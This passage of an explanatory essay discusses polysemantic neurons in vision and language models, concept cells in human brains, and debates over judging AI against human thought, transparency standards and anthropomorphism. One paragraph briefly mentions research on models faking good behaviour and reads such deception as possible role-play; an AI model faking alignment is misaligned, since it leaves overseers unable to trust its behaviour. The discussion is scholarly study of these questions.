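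One of Cammarata's language examples comes closer to this standard. He found a neuron that mostly fired on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that makes ordinary text look like gibberish. He thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, they contained words with "pr". He had identified the "pr" pattern before decoding them, so he couldn't have chosen it to fit what they contained.

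Recursive generalisation is harder to test than a V, because a chain of associations can connect almost any two ideas. "iy" and "do it yourself", for example, seem unrelated without "diy" between them. But the theory implies that a neuron acquires its meanings in a certain order, whereas arbitrary packing gives no reason to expect one. Researchers can check saved copies of a network from different stages of training to see whether "diy" came before "do it yourself". Three meanings could appear in six orders, so one neuron that fits is weak evidence, but a hundred would be convincing.

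Other recent work supports parts of each view. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues report that the same odd groupings of concepts recur in language models with different designs and training, which counts against purely random packing. But they describe the associations behind the groupings as not fully intelligible, which isn't what Cammarata would predict. Superposition could also produce some agreement between models, since they all learn from text in which the same things rarely occur together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computations about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders can. This makes neurons a more promising unit of study than many had assumed, though a circuit can involve few neurons even if each has several meanings.

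*NeuronScope* (2026) still assumes that many neurons respond to a mixture of things. Its method sorts the texts that activate a neuron into groups and writes a separate explanation for each group. Researchers could use it to test Cammarata's claim by checking whether one explanation predicts a neuron's activity as well as several do.

### Neurons in brains

Neuroscientists had faced similar puzzles decades earlier. In the early 1990s, Keiji Tanaka and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of the monkey brain that recognises objects. When they found an object that excited a neuron, they simplified its picture step by step for as long as the neuron kept responding. Many neurons responded just as well to a fairly simple combination of shapes as to the whole object. A neuroscientist who knew this work and saw 4e:55 might well have removed details such as whiskers and headlights from the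 pictures to find which features still excited it.

Neurons further along in the brain can respond to things that look nothing alike. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from neurons in eight people with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to pictures of her masked as Catwoman and to her written name. A face and a string of letters look even less alike than a cat and a car, and we call this neuron's response unified only because we know who Halle Berry is.

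Such neurons, often called concept cells, seem to have a single meaning partly because researchers can show each patient so few pictures. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a neuron in this region responds to roughly half a per cent of the things a person can recognise, which would be 50 to 150 things for someone who recognises 10,000 to 30,000. A patient might see about a hundred pictures in one session. If the responses were independent, about three-quarters of the neurons that responded to anything would respond to only one thing, and so would look like concept cells. Researchers can show InceptionV1 a million pictures, which gives them far more chances to find a second thing that a neuron responds to.

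When a human neuron responds to more than one thing, the things are sometimes related. In 2015, Matias Ison, Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried showed patients pictures of people at famous places. Some neurons that had responded only to the person soon began to respond to the place as well. This resembles Cammarata's branching neurons, although the change in the brain took only a few pictures.

In 2021, Gabriel Goh, Cammarata, Olah and colleagues found neurons resembling concept cells in CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him. These neurons were much less strange than 4e:55 had seemed, but they contributed to mistakes that a person would be very unlikely to make.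 For example, when the researchers stuck a paper label with "iPod" written on it to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

In the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control behaviour, neurons often respond to mixtures that have no simple name. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed 237 neurons from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order and then either recognise or reproduce the sequence. Many neurons responded to particular combinations of picture, position and task. Rigotti and colleagues argued that this mixing is useful, and a small example shows why. Suppose an animal should press a button for a red light in task 1 and for a green light in task 2. One neuron is active at 1 for red and another at 1 for task 2, and otherwise both are at 0. A later neuron that only adds up weighted inputs can't give the right response from these two, because its inputs for the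 two cases that need a press have the same total as its inputs for the two that don't. Add a neuron that is active only for red in task 2, and the sum

red + task 2 − 2 × (red in task 2)

is 1 when the animal should press and 0 when it shouldn't. When the monkeys made mistakes, the neurons' activity distinguished fewer such combinations.

This kind of mixing doesn't explain a cat-car neuron. The prefrontal neurons combined things that occurred together on every trial, whereas superposition is thought to combine things that rarely occur together. But the idea of representing many features with fewer neurons also appears in neuroscience. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, connect superposition in AI models with long-standing questions about how brains encode information.

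A neuroscientist in 2020 should therefore not have been surprised to find a neuron that seemed to have more than one meaning. They should have been more suspicious of the claim that those meanings had nothing in common. For a neuron that recognises objects, Tanaka's results were a good reason to look for a shared shape first, and Cammarata says he found one within seconds of asking.

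## Arguments over using human thought as the standard

A neuroscientist who knew that brain cells often mix signals had some reason not to find the cat-car neuron strange. Many people make the much broader argument that human thought is opaque and patchy, so nobody should find it strange when neural networks are too.

In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2026) says she sometimes hears the argument that people can't always report their own reasoning, beliefs or intentions reliably, so we shouldn't refuse to use those words for AI just because it can't either. *Shared Minds* (Tremblay, 2026) goes further, proposing from a comparison covering 363 articles that human and artificial cognition seem to work through "comparable mechanisms". It also lists opaque decision-making among their shared weaknesses.

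### The argument from human opacity

In a modest form, the argument is valid:

1. People often can't say how they reached an answer, and their beliefs and abilities don't form a consistent whole.
2. Language models often can't say how they reached an answer either, and their knowledge and abilities are just as uneven.
3. A property that people and networks share can't make networks strange in comparison with people.
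4. Therefore, being opaque and patchy doesn't make networks strange.

Experiments on self-reports support much of the first two premises, although people report some causes of their choices accurately. The third follows from what "strange" means. But people often draw the stronger conclusion that nothing about networks is strange, which would follow only if systems that are opaque in similar ways also worked in similar ways.

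A system can be opaque without thinking like a person. The weather, the stock market and the immune system are all hard to see into, and none of them thinks like a person. If 95 per cent of systems that think like people were opaque, and so were 95 per cent of complicated systems that don't, learning that a system is opaque would be no evidence about whether it thinks like a person. Even the same false report can come from different mechanisms. Second-graders who solved 18 + 5 − 5 described the method taught in school when they had taken a shortcut, and Claude described the school method when it had combined an estimate with a last digit.

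People also cope with one another's opacity in ways that don't work for networks. Everyone knows that a person will duck if a bat is swung at their eyes, even though hardly anyone knows how the brain produces a flinch. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, argues that human opacity is tolerable because the hidden processes are stable, much the same in everyone, and safe. They evolved slowly in similar environments, and people have watched each other for a long time. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. Nobody could have predicted from their own experience of seeing fruit that a paper label would make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod.

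Hill's argument doesn't depend on what a system is made of. He thinks we shouldn't trust new kinds of humans with our decisions either, if they appeared as quickly as new AI systems do and might be as indifferent to our concerns. If there were only one kind of AI, and people had observed it for ages and could predict it as well as they predict each other, the difference in trust might disappear.

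He probably makes people sound too uniform and too safe. Adults use at least nine strategies to add two-digit numbers, and opaque human decisions have started wars. His claim about safety is also narrow. He says only that nothing in our hidden processes would lead anyone to turn the universe into paper clips, which some writers fear an AI might do in carrying out its instructions. People who use a model every day learn how it tends to behave, but the developer may replace it within months.

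Given the argument from human opacity, someone who calls Claude alien only because it misdescribes its arithmetic or gives inconsistent answers has to explain why people who do the same are not alien. The argument also shows that we can't conclude a system doesn't reason just because it can't report its reasoning. But it doesn't show that the system does reason. It also doesn't apply to findings about the procedure itself, because adding numbers by placing them on circles would be strange even if people had no idea how they add.

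### Mistaking a difference for a lack of ability

People can also underestimate a network's abilities when they judge it by human standards. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two such errors, auxiliary oversight and mechanistic chauvinism, in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*.

Auxiliary oversight means concluding from a failure that a model lacks an ability, when something else caused the failure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied whether language models could tell that "every child has studied" is better grammar than "every child have studied". They showed a model both sentences and asked it to choose one by answering 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The models often did better by the second method. Answering 1 or 2 requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which is a different skill from using grammar. A researcher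 who tried only the first method would have underestimated what the models knew.

The amount of computation can be a side condition too. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that repeats part of its internal processing as many times as the researcher chooses. They gave it a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. The weights and the question were the same, so the first answer didn't show that the model couldn't answer correctly.

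What counts as a side condition isn't always obvious. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models did as well as the average person, or better, on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tried such puzzles with the alphabet scrambled. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as code execution. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they count.

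Without some rule, a model's defenders could excuse any failure like this. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Counting seems to meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second is debatable, because applying a familiar pattern to an unfamiliar order is arguably what a general ability for analogy involves. It helps to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. If a model could count reliably and still failed, trouble with counting could not excuse the failure.

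Mechanistic chauvinism means treating any substantial difference from the human method as evidence that a model lacks the real ability, however well it performs. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a system that looks up memorised sums can't add, because it has no answer for a sum it hasn't stored, but a system with a general procedure can, whether or not people use that procedure.

The network that adds on a clock passes this test within its range. A table of the pairs it trained on, with random guesses for the rest, would be right about 31 per cent of the time, but the network was right on nearly every pair. It can add, even though it uses trigonometry in a strange way to do so. PC Gamer came close to mechanistic chauvinism when it blamed language models' poor mathematics on Claude's odd but successful method.

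The mechanism still matters, because a strange method can work well in general and fail where nobody thinks to check. The pizza method, for example, is weak when two numbers lie opposite each other on a circle, though no person would find those sums especially hard.

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that human thought is the only proper standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from what people write. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not as a condition a model must meet. If the definition of an ability included facts about neurons, no silicon system could have it, whatever the experiments showed. They also warn against the opposite mistake, in which researchers find a human-like feature that contributes little to what a network does and then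 overestimate how much the network resembles them.

### Measuring machines against an idealised human

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, the philosopher Buckner responds to four common complaints about deep networks: they need too much data, break too easily, can't be understood from inside, and exploit loopholes in the task instead of solving it. He argues that each complaint relies on a biased comparison with humans. For example, a child who watches one dog for a minute sees it from hundreds of angles, so counting the dog as a single example understates how much data the child learns from.

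Buckner draws on an older dispute about whether animals understand what others are thinking. According to the *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, he argues that some psychologists who doubted that they do exaggerated how well people perform on the same tests. He argues that they also overestimated how sophisticated human thinking is, since nobody is certain whether people use elaborate reasoning or simple rules of thumb to understand one another. Buckner thinks sceptics about deep learning show the same bias, which he calls anthropofabulation.

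This charge is fair against anyone who claims that a network is unlike people, because that claim requires evidence about real people. It has less force when the question is whether a network is good enough for a job, which can be judged by comparing its answers with the right ones. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system wants correct diagnoses, and can reasonably set a standard that few doctors meet.

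### Whether algorithms should have to explain more than people do

A related dispute concerns how much a decision-making system should have to explain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics of opaque algorithms often demand explanations no person could provide. A judge's stated reasons for a sentence don't reveal the mental process that gave one factor more weight than another. Research on trials suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, however hard they try to ignore it. Even so, a House of Lords committee wrote in 2018 that no AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should be used unless it can fully explain its decisions.

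Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance uses matter and the laws of physics, the design stance uses parts and their functions, and the intentional stance uses beliefs and desires. From the intentional stance, we can say that Mary stays in on a Saturday night because she is saving for a home and spent too much last week. A list of her brain states would be far longer and less useful.

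Zerilli and colleagues propose that algorithms give the same kind of explanation as Mary does. An insurer's system might tell a driver which factors raised the price, or that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of their driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues think that this is usually enough, and that higher stakes should mean higher standards for people and machines alike. But they say a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

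Most people seem to apply a double standard already. Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) report three experiments suggesting that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. That might explain the double standard, but it doesn't settle whether the standard is a good one. Hill's point about bats and flinches suggests that people can predict one another fairly well even when they are wrong to think they understand how others decide.

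Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with two arguments. One starts from the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to an automatic system, which pushed the plane's nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high. That description is accurate, but it leaves out the fact investigators most needed, that the design let one bad sensor have such an effect. Engineers can change a design much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think we have more responsibility for it.

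They recognise that design explanations sometimes matter for people. When a neurological disorder causes someone to shout obscenities, we cite the disorder rather than a desire to insult. But brains are much harder to examine than algorithms, so we can't ask for such explanations as often.

Their other argument concerns networks whose workings don't correspond to any belief we could name. They imagine a network that recognises dogs partly by calculating

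x₁⁷ · (1 / x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅,

where each x is the colour value of one pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". A simpler explanation that only approximates the network might misrepresent what it does, and without understanding the original we couldn't check. In such cases, they say, only an explanation of the design is available.

The aeroplane example is persuasive about machines in general but less so about opaque ones, because people had written the faulty system's rules and could read them. The second argument is more persuasive about opaque networks than about machines in general. A full list of a network's calculations is a design explanation of a sort, but it may not tell anyone why the network identified a dog. Interpretability offers explanations that fall between readable rules and a list of calculations. Researchers could name Claude's feature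 for Texas in ordinary words and check the name by swapping in the feature for California. If such methods work well enough, fewer networks will be impossible to interpret, like the one Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine.

Hill's objection to Zerilli and colleagues seems stronger than either argument. They say that machine bias can't justify a stricter standard because people are biased too. Hill replies that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, whereas an algorithm may be racist in new ways that are hidden by new means. A reader who knows what to look for may detect a familiar bias from an official's stated reasons but miss an unfamiliar one. The best reason to hold a network to a stricter standard is therefore that its procedure might be strange, and opacity matters because it can prevent anyone from discovering this.

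### Human words for machines

Some researchers think the field is already too ready to treat networks as if they were people. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often papers describe technology in human terms. They took sentences that mention a system, network or model, hid that word, and had a small language model estimate which pronoun could replace it:

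score = log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ].

A score above zero means a human pronoun fits better. An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above zero.

| Abstracts | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, January 2023 to December 2024 | 34% | 40% |
| Computer science papers on large language models, same period | over 40% | 48% |
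| Language-processing research, 2007 to 2022 | 5% | 11% |

The first row draws on 158,847 abstracts and the third on 41,836. Within language-processing research, the three topics with the highest rates were interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems.

The 40 per cent figure is the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero, so the share of anthropomorphic sentences could be much lower. If every abstract had eight relevant sentences, and each sentence had a 6 per cent chance of scoring above zero, 39 per cent of abstracts would have at least one that did. The score also measures wording, and a researcher can write that a model "knows" something without believing that it has a mind. The rise over time is harder to explain away, although part of it may come from a change in what the papers are about.

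Ibrahim and Cheng care more about the assumptions behind the words. They discuss five:

- Human-like methods are the best way to train models.
- Models need to reason about human values in order to be safe and helpful.
- Tests of a model's abilities should resemble tests for people.
- Human-like behaviour in a model calls for human-like judgements about its intentions.
- Talking to a model is like talking to a person.

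Tests designed for people can hide differences between people and AI systems as well as create them. Medical examiners assume that a candidate who gives the right answers hasn't memorised them from billions of pages of text. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that this may be false of an AI system. Ibrahim and Cheng recommend also asking what to expect from a model given its training. A system trained to predict text may do worse on an unusual version of a task even when the logic is the same, and exams written for people aren't designed to detect this.

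The assumption about intentions affects interpretability more directly. Researchers who study whether models fake their good behaviour may treat expressions of discomfort as signs of internal conflict. Ibrahim and Cheng reply that the model might have learned to produce such expressions when its developers trained it to have a human-like character. They suggest treating some apparent deception as role-play, which directs attention to the training data. The role-play explanation is also a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain how the network produces the behaviour.

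Ibrahim and Cheng credit human comparisons with useful advances, including having models reason step by step, but ask researchers to develop other approaches alongside these comparisons. One of their examples is a model that reasons by passing its activations straight back in as input, without turning them into words.

### Machine words for people

Comparing language models with people can also distort our view of people. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) is named after the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. For most of history, only people produced fluent language, so listeners learned to take it as a sign of a mind. Now that language models produce it too, some people may reason in the other direction and infer from the similar language that humans might think like the models.

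Capraro suggests two ways the belief might spread. People may assume from the similar language that the thinking behind it is similar too. They may also pick up the vocabulary and call a memory a "hallucination" or a conversation "prompting". Earlier generations likewise compared the mind to the technology of their day, including hydraulic machines and later computers.

Some comparisons between people and neural networks are legitimate, since people do predict what comes next, imitate others and recombine what they have learned. Capraro objects to treating these similarities as a general account of human thought that leaves out the body, emotions, development and responsibility to others. One version of that account is that all introspection is a story made up afterwards, which he sees as an exaggeration of research such as Nisbett and Wilson's.

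The stronger conclusion drawn from people's limited insight into their own thinking can lead to the same mistake. Someone who starts by defending a model's false account of its arithmetic may end up claiming that people never know why they do anything. Tremblay's "comparable mechanisms" could be another example, depending on the evidence. Capraro's objection applies if people and models are similar only in what they produce, and is much weaker if experiments show that their processes are similar.

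Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. He expects it to make workers seem more replaceable and fluent speech seem like expertise, and he proposes a questionnaire and experiments to find out. Frequent users of language models might be more prone to the belief, or they might know enough about how the models work to reject it.

LLMorphism is by definition a biased belief, and Millière and Rathkopf likewise call a pattern of reasoning biased when it lacks adequate justification. So anyone who wants to refute a comparison between people and networks by calling it LLMorphism or a bias must first show that the evidence for it is inadequate.

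### What to ask of a new finding

If researchers reported that a language model rates rhyming sayings as truer than non-rhyming sayings with the same meaning, a headline might call the finding bizarre.

Someone worried about anthropocentric bias would ask how real people do on the same test. In 2000, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh reported that people rated unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "woes unite foes", as more accurate than versions without the rhyme, such as "woes unite enemies". The model would therefore be making a mistake that people also make.

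Someone worried about anthropomorphism would ask what evidence, beyond the similar result, shows that the model comes to favor rhyming sayings in the same way people do. One explanation for the effect in people is that rhymes are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for truth. A model might prefer them for a different reason, such as having seen them more often in its training text. Researchers could test this with newly written sayings absent from the training data. If the preference remained, they could look for features that respond to rhyme and check whether suppressing them changed the model's ratings.
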